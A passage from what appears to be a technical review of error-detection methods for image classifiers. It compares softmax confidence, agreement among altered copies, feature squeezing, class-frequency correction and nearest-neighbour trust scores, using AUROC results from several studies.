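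Kalita and Singh turn this into a theorem. Their redundancy condition is that, among images with the same logits, the shifts have no connection with whether the prediction is right. When it holds, no score that combines the logits with agreement can have a higher AUROC than the best possible score from the logits alone.

Despite the theorem, agreement could still detect errors better than softmax confidence in practice, because nobody knows the best possible score from the logits and softmax confidence may fall well short of it. The theorem's condition may also be false for real networks, since Han and colleagues' formula allows images with the same margin to have different agreement. Those differences would help detect errors only if they were related to whether the prediction is wrong.

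Kalita and Singh sorted the images in each of 84 evaluations of frozen networks into ten groups by margin. Within each group, they measured how well the length of the shift separated right predictions from wrong ones. The average AUROC was 0.515, and it was above 0.5 in only 37 of the 84 evaluations, which is indistinguishable from guessing. Agreement did little better within the groups, at 0.535. Some images moved more than others, but at a given margin, misclassified images moved about as far as correctly classified ones.

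### Results on unaltered images

The redundancy argument predicts that agreement should not beat confidence on ordinary images, and it didn't. For the frozen convolutional networks, the AUROC was as follows:

| Score | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | Scenes | All four datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.883 | 0.950 | 0.892 | 0.876 |
| Margin | 0.883 | 0.950 | 0.891 | 0.874 |
| Consistency score | 0.802 | 0.918 | 0.861 | 0.819 |
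| Agreement alone | 0.737 | 0.766 | 0.683 | 0.700 |

The consistency score scored lower than softmax confidence on all 16 pairs of network and dataset, by an average of 0.057 (95% confidence interval 0.043 to 0.073). Agreement alone scored much lower than the full consistency score, so most of the consistency score's ranking ability seems to come from the changes in confidence.

Agreement is weak partly because six copies allow only seven possible values. On STL-10, the copies kept the original label at least 97.4% of the time for each of these networks. Even one changed label lowers an image's agreement by a sixth, so at least 84% of the images must have kept the original label on all six copies and therefore tie at the top score.

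More copies would break some of these ties, but may not make agreement outperform confidence. Karr and colleagues used all 404 neighbours of each DNA read, and agreement still only matched the classifier's own probability. Stronger changes would also break ties, but when Kalita and Singh increased the strength of all six changes in steps, the consistency score's AUROC on one group of networks fell from 0.903 to 0.755, while softmax confidence stayed at 0.920.

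The results were similar for the other groups of models:

| Models | Evaluations | Softmax confidence | Consistency score | Agreement alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen convolutional networks | 48 | 0.876 | 0.819 | 0.700 |
| Frozen vision transformers | 36 | 0.891 | 0.855 | 0.707 |
| Networks trained entirely on CIFAR-10 | 42 | 0.920 | 0.904 | 0.781 |
| Thirteen varied frozen networks | 39 | 0.865 | 0.778 | 0.704 |
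| Groups of five last layers on one network | 36 | 0.854 | 0.786 | 0.678 |

The gap was smallest, at 0.016, for the networks trained entirely on CIFAR-10. Even there, the consistency score won only 3 of 42 evaluations. It won 6 of 36 for the transformers, all on STL-10, and none in the last two groups.

Agreement did not help catch the errors that matter most, the confident ones. Kalita and Singh looked at predictions with a softmax confidence of 0.90 or more, about 600 images per evaluation, with 15 errors among them. Agreement had an AUROC of 0.508 on these predictions, which is close to chance. The margin reached 0.773, so the logits still held a fair amount of information about which confident predictions were wrong.

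Combining the scores didn't help either. Adding agreement to a model that already used softmax confidence and the margin raised the AUROC by 0.001, and adding the change in confidence as well lowered it by 0.001. This result matters more than how the scores performed individually, because a weak score can still help if it catches errors the others miss.

Kalita and Singh also tried other ways of measuring the change in confidence. The best raised the consistency score's AUROC from 0.819 to 0.833, still more than 0.04 below that of softmax confidence. Changing the weight on agreement made almost no difference. Checking six neighbours made each prediction 8 to 15 times slower.

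### Averaging over altered copies

One way of using neighbours, test-time augmentation, did beat softmax confidence. It averages the confidence over the copies instead of counting how many keep the label. Kalita and Singh tested it with mirror images and two-pixel shifts. For the networks trained entirely on CIFAR-10, averaging gave an AUROC of 0.939, against 0.920 for softmax confidence on the original alone. Kalita and Singh had predicted before running these tests that no score of this kind would beat softmax confidence, and they report that the prediction failed.

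Averaging the copies' probabilities keeps information that is lost when counting matching labels. Suppose three copies of one photograph get "cat" with probabilities of 0.51, 0.55 and 0.53, and three copies of another get it with 0.98, 0.99 and 0.97. All the copies agree in both cases, but the averages are 0.53 and 0.98. Kalita and Singh suggest that each copy gives a slightly noisy estimate of the probability that the label is right, so averaging several brings the estimate closer to the truth. Agreement adds only a cruder estimate of the same probability.

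Results from the thirteen frozen networks, which cover both ways of using altered copies, support this. Averaging over the copies had an AUROC of 0.865, and counting their labels had 0.742. Softmax confidence on the original image also had 0.865, so running the networks on altered copies did not improve AUROC.

*I Can't Believe TTA Is Not Better* (2026) reports that averaging predictions over altered copies of an image can also make the classification of medical images worse, in tests on small pictures of tissue, skin lesions and blood cells. Averaging relies on the assumption that a network treats altered copies, on average, much as it treats the original, and this assumption failed systematically in those tests. A user should therefore try averaging on labelled images from the same source as the images to be classified before relying on it.

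### A no-flip certificate from the margin

If the margin mostly determines whether a label will flip, a user may not need to run the neighbours at all. Kalita and Singh use the inequality to build a certificate that a prediction will survive their six changes:

1. Take 1,000 images from the same source as the images to come. They don't need labels.
2. Make the six copies of each, and record √2 times the length of the longest shift.
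3. Sort these 1,000 numbers and choose a threshold that about 95% of them do not exceed (the 951st smallest, to be exact).
4. Certify a new image if its margin is above the threshold.

A certified image has a margin above the threshold, so it can flip only if its longest shift, multiplied by √2, reaches that margin and therefore also exceeds the threshold. If the new image comes from the same source as the 1,000, the chance that the multiplied shift exceeds the threshold is at most 5%. The method is a form of conformal prediction, which sets thresholds by ranking a new case among earlier ones and needs no assumptions about how the network works.

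Unlike Cohen and colleagues' randomised smoothing, the certificate leaves the classifier unchanged and needs one run per new image. It is also much weaker, because it covers six specific kinds of change and holds only on average over images, while the smoothing guarantee covers every possible change within a radius.

| Allowed chance of being certified and flipping | Images certified | Accuracy of certified images | Accuracy of the rest |
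|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12.6% | 97.7% | 84.1% |
| 5% | 23.2% | 98.9% | 82.6% |
| 10% | 29.5% | 99.2% | 81.4% |

The guarantee held in all 84 evaluations at every level. At the 5% level, only 0.02% of images were certified and then flipped. The safety margin is very wide because the threshold allows for unusually long shifts that all push in the worst direction.

However, the guarantee is weaker than it sounds because it limits the share of *all* images that are both certified and unstable. When 23.2% of images are certified, a 5% limit would still allow the predictions for more than a fifth of them to flip. The share of images certified ranged from 63.5% for transformers on STL-10 to 1.2% for convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, where the 5% limit would hold even if every certified prediction flipped. The low flip rates that Kalita and Singh observed are therefore much stronger evidence of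 stability than the guarantee.

A certificate also does not mean that the label is right. Certified predictions were usually right, but a certificate only shows that the margin exceeds a threshold, and predictions with large margins tend to be right anyway.

### Larger images and other tasks

Kalita and Singh tested small images, between 28 and 150 pixels across, and trained only the last layer of most of their networks for the task. They used only six mild changes and did not have people check that these preserved the labels. The results might differ for larger images, other networks or a better choice of neighbours. Kalita and Singh also found exceptions where noise or an attacker had corrupted the input.

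Wider surveys give little reason to expect a different answer on ordinary inputs. In *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, none of the nine scores consistently beat softmax confidence. Kalita and Singh also cite a 2026 benchmark by Steinmetz and colleagues, *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification under Realistic Distribution Shifts*, in which no single score was best in all settings. These surveys compare many kinds of score, so they are only indirect evidence about agreement.

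Mahbub, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *SpatialUQ*, supply a direct test on full-sized photographs. Their neighbours are five crops, the four quarters of the picture and its centre, each enlarged to the original size. They average the network's probabilities over the crops and measure how far this average is from the probabilities for the whole picture. These are the AUROCs for three networks on 50,000 ImageNet photographs:

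| Network | Crop score | Softmax confidence | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.717 | 0.913 | 0.917 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.710 | 0.923 | 0.937 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 0.641 | 0.913 | 0.936 |

Softmax confidence won by an even wider margin than in Kalita and Singh's tests. The combined score did slightly better than confidence alone, by 0.004 to 0.023. Mahbub and colleagues take this as a sign that the crops carry some extra information. They may be right, but the combined score also includes entropy, and its weights were fitted to labelled photographs, so part of the gain could come from making better use of the original output, as with Bahat and colleagues' learned detector.

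Crops are also doubtful as neighbouring inputs, because a crop that keeps a quarter of a photograph may leave out the animal that the photograph is labelled for. A changed prediction is then not evidence that the classifier lacks robustness.

The crop score did better in object detection, where a network has to find everything in a picture. For two such networks it scored 0.800 and 0.747, compared with 0.602 and 0.702 for confidence. Entropy, which needs no crops, was better than both at 0.884 and 0.912. Combining all of them scored just 0.001 higher than entropy alone.

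### The case for agreement on chest X-rays

Mahbub and colleagues' strongest result for neighbours comes from chest X-rays taken at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). An X-ray can show several of 14 findings, so the network gives a separate probability for each. On 25,596 test images, the crop score had an AUROC of 0.784, compared with 0.401 for confidence and 0.664 for the dropout method. The crop score used 6 runs per image, while dropout used 30. It came close to the 0.813 of a group of five separately trained networks.

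Mahbub and colleagues defined error differently. For each X-ray, they added up the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the true findings, then counted the quarter of images with the largest totals as failures, rather than checking whether each label was right.

Agreement's advantage over confidence is also smaller than it looks. Confidence had an AUROC of 0.401, which is below 0.5, so the network tended to be more confident on the failures. Entropy scored 0.177. Mahbub and colleagues describe both as close to chance, but 0.177 is far from it. Treating low entropy as the warning sign would give an AUROC of 0.823 from a single run, better than the crop score. This also explains why their combined score reached 0.832 and why removing entropy lowered it most.

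A likely cause is the network's training. Mahbub and colleagues gave extra weight to rare findings, which encourages high probabilities even though most findings are absent from most X-rays. The network would then do worst where its probabilities are highest. A user would need some labelled X-rays to discover that the order should be reversed. The crop score works without them, which is a real advantage, but only over a confidence score read in the wrong order.

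For two other networks, reversing the order of the confidence scores would beat the crops in only one case. With CLIP, a general model trained on images and captions, confidence scored 0.095, so its reverse would score 0.905, against 0.825 for the crops. With BiomedCLIP, a medical version, reversed confidence would score 0.794, against 0.899 for the crops. The BiomedCLIP result is the best evidence among these for a neighbour score on unaltered images, although reversed entropy might score higher still.

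The crop score also depended on what the X-ray showed. Its AUROC was 0.979 for pneumonia, which usually affects a wide area, but 0.368 for nodules, which are small and may appear in only one or two crops. Using 16 crops raised the AUROC for nodules to 0.589.

Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, used the same NIH collection but a more familiar definition of error. They mainly tested whether heatmaps of the regions behind a prediction could reveal mistakes, and compared the heatmaps with simpler scores. They trained two networks and checked whether each finding a network reported was really there. Between 47% and 66% of the reported findings were false alarms, depending on the network and the hospital, so there were many errors to detect.

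The neighbour score was the difference between a finding's probability on the X-ray and on its mirror image. The margin was the distance between the finding's logit and the cutoff for reporting it. At the NIH, the margin separated true findings from false alarms with an AUROC of 0.646 for one network and 0.660 for the other. It was the best single score in five of six combinations of network and hospital. The exception was a convolutional network at Stanford, where the mirror-image score had an AUROC of 0.616 and the margin 0.607. That network reported only 480 findings there, so a gap that small could easily be due to chance.

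Chapagai and colleagues calculated the margin from the average of the probabilities for the X-ray and its mirror image, so it depended on a neighbouring input as well as the original. They therefore compared two ways of using the same neighbour, and averaging the outputs usually worked better than measuring how far apart they were.

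## Where confidence is misled, and where the neighbours are wrong too

On ordinary images, agreement among slightly altered copies ranked predictions less well than softmax confidence did. This can change when a corruption in the input makes the network overconfident, because a copy with the corruption removed can provide information missing from the original output. But checking neighbours doesn't help when the network gives them all the same wrong label.

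### Feature squeezing

*Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) used the idea of removing a corruption as a way to detect adversarial examples. It "squeezes" an image by discarding detail a network shouldn't need. One way is to round each colour value to one of a few levels. Another is median smoothing, which replaces each pixel with the middle value from a small window around it. This removes isolated odd pixels but keeps the edges of objects.

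The check has three steps:

1. Run the network on the image and on a squeezed copy.
2. Add up the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities, which gives a score from 0 to 2.
3. Reject the image if the score is above a threshold.

Suppose the network gives an image probabilities of 0.90 for "cat", 0.06 for "dog" and 0.04 for "fox". If smoothing changes these to 0.86, 0.09 and 0.05, the changes add up to a score of 0.08. If it changes them to 0.20, 0.75 and 0.05, the score is 1.40. A manipulated image gets its wrong label from a precise pattern of small changes. Smoothing destroys much of that pattern but leaves the animal visible, so if the label then changes, the pattern probably produced the original label.

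For this to work, squeezing must undo the manipulation and must leave most predictions for genuine images as they were. Xu and colleagues tested both conditions on CIFAR-10, using eleven attacks:

| Squeezing | Accuracy on manipulated images | Accuracy on genuine images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.3% | 94.8% |
| 32 levels per colour | 20.6% | 94.6% |
| 16 levels per colour | 44.8% | 93.1% |
| Median smoothing, 2 × 2 pixels | 77.3% | 89.3% |

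Median smoothing undid the most manipulations but also spoiled the most predictions on genuine images. It must have changed the label of at least 5.5% of the genuine images, so rejecting every image whose label changed would cause many false alarms. Xu and colleagues instead set the threshold so that at most 5% of a sample of genuine images exceeded it, which requires no manipulated images.

The best combination of squeezers for each dataset detected 98% of successful manipulations on handwritten digits, 85% on CIFAR-10 and 86% on ImageNet. Between 4% and 8% of genuine images set off false alarms. The CIFAR-10 figure is an average across attacks, with detection rates ranging from 21% to 100%.

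### Noisy images

Kalita and Singh found a similar effect with accidental corruption. They used 14 networks trained entirely on CIFAR-10, along with CIFAR-10-C, a public set of CIFAR-10 test images with 19 kinds of corruption at five strengths. For each corrupted image they made the same six neighbours as before, including a slightly blurred copy.

Over all 19 corruptions together, the consistency score had an AUROC of 0.828 and softmax confidence had 0.835. But on the four kinds of random noise, the consistency score beat the margin by 0.05 to 0.11. It was about 0.04 worse than the margin on images that were already blurred, and about equal or worse on weather and digital effects.

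Blur was the most useful of the six changes on noisy images. A score based on the blurred copy alone had an AUROC of 0.878, while the margin had 0.753. Suppose the earlier photographs of a cat and a dog, which both get logits of 5, 3 and 1 for "cat", "dog" and "fox", are noisy. Blurring hardly changes the logits for the cat. For the dog, it removes some of the noise that raised the logit for "cat", and the logits become 2.5, 4 and 1. The outputs for the blurred copies therefore show which prediction is wrong, although the outputs for the originals were identical.

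The benefit was largest where confidence was most inflated. Kalita and Singh measured over-confidence as average confidence minus accuracy, which was 0.38 on average for the noisy images. They also built detectors that used both confidence and the neighbours' behaviour, and measured how much adding the neighbours' behaviour raised the AUROC. Across the 19 corruptions, the rank correlation between this gain and over-confidence was 0.88. Several of the corruptions are closely related, though, so they aren't 19 independent tests.

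### Detecting errors under unfamiliar noise

The combined detector gained 0.13 in AUROC on noisy images, but this was after Kalita and Singh had fitted it to labelled examples of the same corruption. A system in use seldom has such examples. With other examples, the gain was much smaller:

| Labelled images used to fit the detector | Gain in AUROC on noisy images |
|---|---|
| The same kind of noise | 0.13 |
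| Other corruptions, including other kinds of noise | 0.067 |
| Unaltered images only | 0.009 |
| Other corruptions, but no noise | 0.002 |

The gain nearly disappeared when the detector was fitted without noisy images. For blurred images, a detector fitted without blurred examples did 0.046 worse than one that used confidence alone.

Neither the consistency score on its own nor a comparison with one blurred copy needs fitting, and both beat the margin under noise. But the margin is better on ordinary images and on most other corruptions, so the user has to know when to rely on the other two. Confidence is better than the consistency score for detecting that the data have changed. Kalita and Singh tested alarms for corrupted data, choosing each threshold on some corruptions and testing it on others. The alarm based on softmax confidence had a balanced accuracy of 0.94, and the one based on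 the consistency score had 0.72, where guessing would give 0.5.

A blur check therefore seems most useful where someone already expects noise, such as in pictures from a camera that often works in poor light. The camera's owner could also label some of its pictures and fit a combined detector to them.

### Predicting which pictures will fail later

Corrupted copies can also help predict failures before any real corruption has occurred. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations*, looked for images that a network classifies correctly now but would misclassify if someone photographed them from a screen or a print. For each image, they made 18 corrupted copies and averaged the probability the network gave to the correct label across them. They picked the 20% of images with the lowest averages and counted how many of the later failures were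 among them.

The table gives the average results for 44 classifiers when the new photographs were of reasonable quality.

| How the riskiest fifth was chosen | Failures found, screens | Failures found, prints |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence on the original | 58% | 36% |
| Average over 18 geometric and brightness changes | 60% | 37% |
| Average over 18 corrupted copies | 67% | 45% |

The last two rows used the same number of copies, so the advantage came from the choice of neighbours. That advantage may be due to the kind of change or simply to its strength, and the comparison doesn't separate the two. For the worst photographs of prints, the average over corrupted copies had an AUROC of only 0.512, close to guessing.

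Every original prediction in this test was right, so the results are about robustness, not error detection. They support checking neighbours to find fragile predictions, provided that the neighbours resemble the inputs the network will receive in use.

### Confident mistakes without a known corruption

Networks also make confident mistakes on uncorrupted photographs. *A3Rank* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2024) shows two photographs of dogs. A network labelled one "dog" with a confidence of 0.980 and the other "cat" with 0.971, so a filter that rejects low-confidence predictions would accept both. The paper's method ranks the predictions that pass such a filter by how much the network's output changes when the image is altered. The failure rate among its top-ranked images was, on average, 164% higher than among those of five earlier methods.

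A3Rank uses the sizes of the probabilities as well as the labels, which may explain why it helped find confident mistakes even though agreement was close to chance on confident predictions. In Kalita and Singh's tests, the consistency score, which also uses more than the labels, reached 0.692 on these predictions. The margin did better, and it was not among the five methods that A3Rank outperformed. So altered copies can help find confident mistakes, but it is not clear that they do this better than the margin.

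### Deliberately manipulated images

Manipulation can inflate confidence far more than noise does. Kalita and Singh attacked the same 14 networks with a standard method that changes each colour value by at most 2, 4 or 8 steps out of 255. They measured how well each score separated unaltered images from manipulated ones using the AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen unaltered image scores higher than a randomly chosen manipulated one.

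| Score | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.370 | 0.105 | 0.023 |
| Agreement alone | 0.761 | 0.774 | 0.709 |
| Consistency score | 0.829 | 0.800 | 0.726 |
| Movement of the internal description | 0.914 | 0.936 | 0.888 |

Kalita and Singh predicted before the experiment that the consistency score would beat confidence and the margin, and it did in all 42 runs at every strength. At the smallest strength, it was also much better than confidence at ranking right predictions above wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.87 versus 0.32 on the mixed set of images.

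As with the chest X-rays, it would help to treat *high* confidence as the warning sign. This would give 0.63 at the smallest strength and 0.977 at the largest, where it would easily beat the consistency score. But it would also reject the network's most confident predictions for genuine images, which are usually right. A low consistency score, by contrast, is a warning sign for ordinary errors as well as for this attack.

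The method in the last row of the table also uses the six neighbours, but it ignores the labels and measures how far the output of the network's second-to-last layer moves between the original and its neighbours. This worked best at all three strengths, so reducing each neighbour to a label, or even to a label and a confidence, discards useful information.

The type of neighbour mattered too. When Kalita and Singh used only the copy with faint added noise, the consistency score's AUROC was 0.583 at the smallest strength and 0.061 at the largest. Faint noise does little to undo a manipulation, so it does not meet the first of the two conditions for feature squeezing.

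All these results come from an attack that doesn't account for the check. An attacker who knows about the check can defeat it, but then succeeds much less often at changing the network's predictions.

When Kalita and Singh gave the CIFAR-10 networks photographs of house numbers, which were unfamiliar to them, the consistency score separated these from CIFAR-10 images less well than softmax confidence did (AUROC 0.841 versus 0.890). Unlike a manipulated image, an unfamiliar one has no added pattern for blur to remove. Networks can also give the same label to neighbouring inputs far from their training data, as the DNA classifier did.

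### When every neighbour gets the same wrong label

Agreement compares a model with itself, so it can't reveal an error that all the neighbours share, however many of them someone checks.

If a classifier labels every cat and dog correctly, swapping the names "cat" and "dog" on its outputs makes it wrong about all of them. For each image, the confidence, the margin and the agreement among neighbouring predictions stay the same, so no score computed only from the model's outputs can reveal the error. Finding it requires outside information, such as some labelled examples.

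Retinal scans provide a real example of widespread stable errors. One dataset Kalita and Singh used has small scans in four classes: normal, drusen (deposits under the retina) and two other conditions. Four frozen convolutional networks classified 62% to 65% of the test scans correctly, but agreement averaged 0.91 to 0.93.

These averages alone show that many wrong predictions were stable. One network had an accuracy of 0.629 and an average agreement of 0.913. Even if all the disagreement had occurred on the 37.1% of scans that the network got wrong, average agreement on those scans would have been about 0.77.

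A rotation of 2 degrees leaves such small images unchanged, so one of the six "neighbours" was identical to the original scan. This slightly inflated the agreement. Counting only the other five changes would lower the average by one or two percentage points.

Kalita and Singh summarise stable errors with a gap, defined as accuracy minus the average consistency score. This equals the average instability minus the error rate, so it is negative for almost any model. The gap was between −0.28 and −0.32 for these four networks, and between −0.01 and −0.07 for the same kinds of network on the other three datasets.

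The gap may arise partly because the networks learned their features from ImageNet photographs, which look nothing like retinal scans. Training the last layer for longer made no difference, but retraining all the layers of two networks raised accuracy by about 0.1 and roughly halved the gap. However, a network trained only on retinal scans still had a gap of −0.206. At about the same accuracy, Kalita and Singh found a gap of −0.331 for this network and −0.308 for the ImageNet-based version. Learning from photographs is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap.

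### Skewed class frequencies

The mix of classes also differed between the training and test scans. In training, 47.2% of the scans were normal and 8.0% showed drusen, but each class made up a quarter of the test set. *MedMNIST v2* (2021), which describes this version of the scans, took the test images from a separate part of the source data.

*Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) defines label shift as a change in how common the classes are while the appearance of each class stays the same. A network trained on data in which drusen is rare learns to require strong evidence before predicting it. One frozen network recognised only 12% of the drusen scans, and its wrong predictions for the rest were as stable as any other predictions.

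If the true frequencies are known, correcting for them is simple. For each class, multiply the network's probability by the class's test frequency divided by its training frequency, then rescale the results so that they add up to 1. Here is an invented example with the real frequencies:

| Class | Network's probability | Test ÷ training frequency | Corrected probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.33 |
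| Drusen | 0.20 | 3.13 | 0.55 |
| Choroidal neovascularisation | 0.06 | 0.73 | 0.04 |
| Diabetic macular oedema | 0.04 | 2.38 | 0.08 |

The label changes from "normal" to "drusen". The correction adds a fixed amount to each class's logit, whatever the scan. The bias it removes is therefore the same for a scan and all its neighbours, so comparing them does not reveal it.

Kalita and Singh applied this correction to 33 runs, including those with retrained networks. The average gap shrank by about 40%, from −0.264 to −0.162, and the share of drusen scans recognised rose from 14% to 53%. When they estimated the test set's class frequencies without labels, the gap shrank by only about 15%, to −0.224. They do not explain the rest of the gap. For frozen networks, a gap of about −0.10 to −0.13 remained even on scans with the same class frequencies as the training data.

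### Making two classes rare on purpose

Kalita and Singh reproduced the problem on CIFAR-10 to test whether skewed class frequencies can cause stable errors. They removed most of the bird and cat images from the training data, trained the last layer of an otherwise frozen network on the remaining images, and tested it on equal numbers of every class.

| Bird and cat images kept | Birds and cats recognised | Agreement on birds and cats | Gap | Gap after correction |
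|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 77% | 0.87 | −0.060 | −0.060 |
| 10% | 48% | 0.81 | −0.101 | −0.070 |
| 2% | 9% | 0.82 | −0.175 | −0.083 |

With 2% of the images kept, the network was wrong about 91% of the birds and cats, but agreement on them had fallen only from 0.87 to 0.82. Agreement alone would have given little sign of how far accuracy had dropped. Correcting for the class frequencies removed about 80% of the increase in the gap. This is stronger evidence than the retinal scans provide, because Kalita and Singh changed only the class frequencies.

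### An under-trained model that looked normal

A model's confidence can also be badly wrong without affecting its consistency. Kalita and Singh retrained the last layer of one CIFAR-10 network in different ways. In one version they stopped after only 50 training steps, and in another they randomly switched off 90% of the last layer's inputs each time the network ran.

| Last layer | Accuracy | Average confidence | Agreement | Consistency score |
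|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.921 | 0.963 | 0.943 | 0.955 |
| Stopped after 50 steps | 0.793 | 0.255 | 0.909 | 0.945 |
| 90% switched off at random | 0.429 | 0.508 | 0.249 | 0.477 |

The consistency score detected the version with random switching, whose answers varied from run to run. But the score was almost normal for the under-trained version, which was right 79% of the time with an average confidence of only 26%. Its confidence was low for both the original images and their neighbours, so it barely changed between them. Comparing confidence with accuracy reveals this fault at once, but requires labelled images.

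### Stable errors that several models share

Models often make the same stable errors, so asking a second model may not reveal them. In Wei and colleagues' tests with photographed screens, the classifiers misclassified about 10.5% of the original images. On average, 38% of these images kept the same wrong label in the new photographs, while 73% of the correctly classified images kept their right label. Error detection depends on this difference in stability, but over a third of the wrong labels persisted despite a fairly severe change.

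Wrong answers were most stable when other models shared them. A wrong answer persisted 61% of the time when at least three quarters of the models from other families gave the same answer to the original image, and 27% of the time when at most a quarter did. Some of these shared answers may be reasonable and the official label wrong, but Wei and colleagues had not yet had people check this.

The same pattern occurs outside image classification. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, gave two language models financial questions with known answers and altered versions of each question, such as paraphrases or reordered options. A filter that accepted only highly consistent answers kept 89.7% of the items and lowered the error rate from 8.7% to 5.8%. About a third of the rejected answers were wrong, so inconsistency was a useful warning.

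But 60% of the wrong answers passed the filter, and in 78% of those cases the model gave the same wrong answer to every version. The two models also shared stable errors on 159 items, about 3.5 times as many as Zhang and colleagues would have expected if the models had failed independently.

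## Comparing a prediction with labelled examples nearby

Running a model on altered copies of an input only produces more of the model's own answers, which may all be wrong. Another check compares the prediction with the labels people have given to the stored examples closest to the test input, usually from the training set. Closeness is the distance between two lists of numbers, which can be the raw features or the output of one of the network's layers.

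Labelled neighbours can reveal a mistake that can't be detected from the model's outputs alone. With the swapped "cat" and "dog" outputs described earlier, most photographs that the classifier labels "dog" will have stored photographs labelled "cat" as their closest neighbours. The network has usually trained on these labels already, so looking them up again helps mainly where training made poor use of them.

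### The trust score

Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, turned this comparison into a single number, the trust score. They compute it as follows:

1. Within each class, measure how far each stored example is from its tenth-nearest neighbour of the same class. Discard a fixed share of the examples, starting with the greatest distances, because these may be outliers.
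2. Measure the distance from the test input to the nearest remaining example of the predicted class.
3. Measure the distance from the test input to the nearest remaining example of any other class.
4. Divide the distance to the other class by the distance to the predicted class.

Suppose a network labels a photograph "cat". The closest stored example labelled "cat" is 1.0 away from the photograph, but that example is far from all the other cats, perhaps because somebody mislabelled a dog. The next closest cat is 4.0 away from the photograph, and the closest dog is 2.0 away.

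| | Nearest cat | Nearest example of another class | Trust score for "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before discarding outliers | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| After discarding outliers | 4.0 | 2.0 | 0.5 |

A trust score above 1 means that the closest remaining example has the predicted label. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest stored example, would therefore predict the same label as the network. The score does not use the network's probabilities, so a prediction with a confidence of 0.51 can score as high as one with 0.99.

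Jiang and colleagues proved that, with enough examples and well-behaved classes, a prediction with a sufficiently low score differs from the best possible classifier's prediction, and one with a sufficiently high score matches it. The score does not identify the mistakes that even the best classifier makes where classes overlap.

The number of examples needed can also be very large. Part of the error bound in their proof shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/(2D)), where n is the number of examples and D is the number of features or, if smaller, the number of directions in which the examples actually vary. Halving this part takes 2^(2D) times as many examples, which is 64 times as many for D = 3 and about a trillion times for D = 20.

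### Where the trust score beats confidence

Jiang and colleagues first tested the trust score on five small public datasets, using logistic regression, random forests and neural networks as the classifiers. They sorted the predictions by score, then checked how many of the highest-scoring ones were right and how many of the lowest-scoring ones were wrong. The trust score consistently did better than the classifier's own confidence. Its advantage shrank as they trained one network for longer and the network's accuracy rose, as expected if a better-trained network has already used most of the information in the labels.

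This lead mostly disappeared on images. Jiang and colleagues tested handwritten digits, house numbers, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, measuring distances between the outputs of the networks' late layers. They concluded that the score may help little or not at all on such data, and they described the outcome on CIFAR-100 as "essentially a negative result".

Deng, Xiong and Hooi (2023), in *Great Models Think Alike*, later compared the trust score with softmax confidence on six sets of photographs. These are the AUROCs for a convolutional network and a vision transformer:

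| Dataset | Confidence, convolutional | Trust score, convolutional | Confidence, transformer | Trust score, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.942 | 0.958 | 0.964 | 0.971 |
| STL-10 | 0.957 | 0.977 | 0.986 | 0.993 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.884 | 0.891 | 0.927 | 0.923 |
| Food (101 dishes) | 0.888 | 0.857 | 0.928 | 0.890 |
| Birds (200 species) | 0.860 | 0.845 | 0.882 | 0.875 |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 0.862 | 0.754 | 0.854 | 0.825 |

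The trust score performed better in all four comparisons on the ten-class datasets but worse in seven of the eight on datasets with 100 classes or more. One plausible reason is that with so many classes, an example of a wrong class is nearly always close by.

A cruder distance measure did worse even with ten classes. In the CIFAR-10 test described earlier, Gogulapati also measured how far each image was from the average position of its predicted class inside the network. This distance had an AUROC of 0.822, against 0.923 for softmax confidence. Adding it to a detector that already used confidence and entropy lowered the detector's AUROC from 0.924 to 0.881. When only 250 labelled images were available for setting a threshold, the detector that included distance could not guarantee an error rate below 5%. The result shows that an extra signal can make a detector worse, but it isn't direct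 evidence against the trust score, because the test used one network trained once and the distance measure ignored the distance to other classes.

### Learning how much the neighbours should count

The trust score uses a fixed formula and discards the classifier's probabilities. *Birds of a Feather Trust Together* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2022) trains a small network to combine those probabilities with distances to stored examples. For every class, the method finds the few stored examples nearest to the input and turns each distance d into a similarity, exp(−d). An example at distance 1 has a similarity of 0.37, and one at distance 3 has 0.05. The small network receives these similarities and the classifier's probabilities, and learns from held-out labelled examples to predict the right class. The new score is the probability it gives to the class the classifier predicted.

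They compared AUROCs on datasets of letter shapes, satellite readings and credit card defaults:

| Dataset | Classifier | Confidence | Trust score | Learned score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | Logistic regression | 0.853 | 0.958 | 0.991 |
| Letters | Random forest | 0.939 | 0.910 | 0.965 |
| Letters | Neural network | 0.907 | 0.885 | 0.950 |
| Satellite | Logistic regression | 0.881 | 0.916 | 0.934 |
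| Satellite | Random forest | 0.903 | 0.885 | 0.912 |
| Satellite | Neural network | 0.844 | 0.881 | 0.918 |
| Card defaults | Logistic regression | 0.652 | 0.616 | 0.676 |
| Card defaults | Random forest | 0.689 | 0.597 | 0.693 |
| Card defaults | Neural network | 0.690 | 0.602 | 0.697 |

The trust score beat confidence in only three of the nine rows, so having few features is not enough to make it work. It did worst on card defaults, where customers with similar records probably often have different outcomes. It did best with logistic regression, which is limited to straight boundaries and so leaves much of the information in the training labels unused.

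The learned score beat confidence every time, though by less than 0.01 for two of the three classifiers on card defaults. Some of its gain doesn't come from the neighbours, since temperature scaling alone raised the AUROC of confidence from 0.907 to 0.938 for the neural network on letters. Xiong and colleagues also trained one version of their small network on the classifier's probabilities alone and another on the similarities alone. The full version beat both on all seven tabular datasets in this test, which is good evidence that the neighbours help on those datasets.

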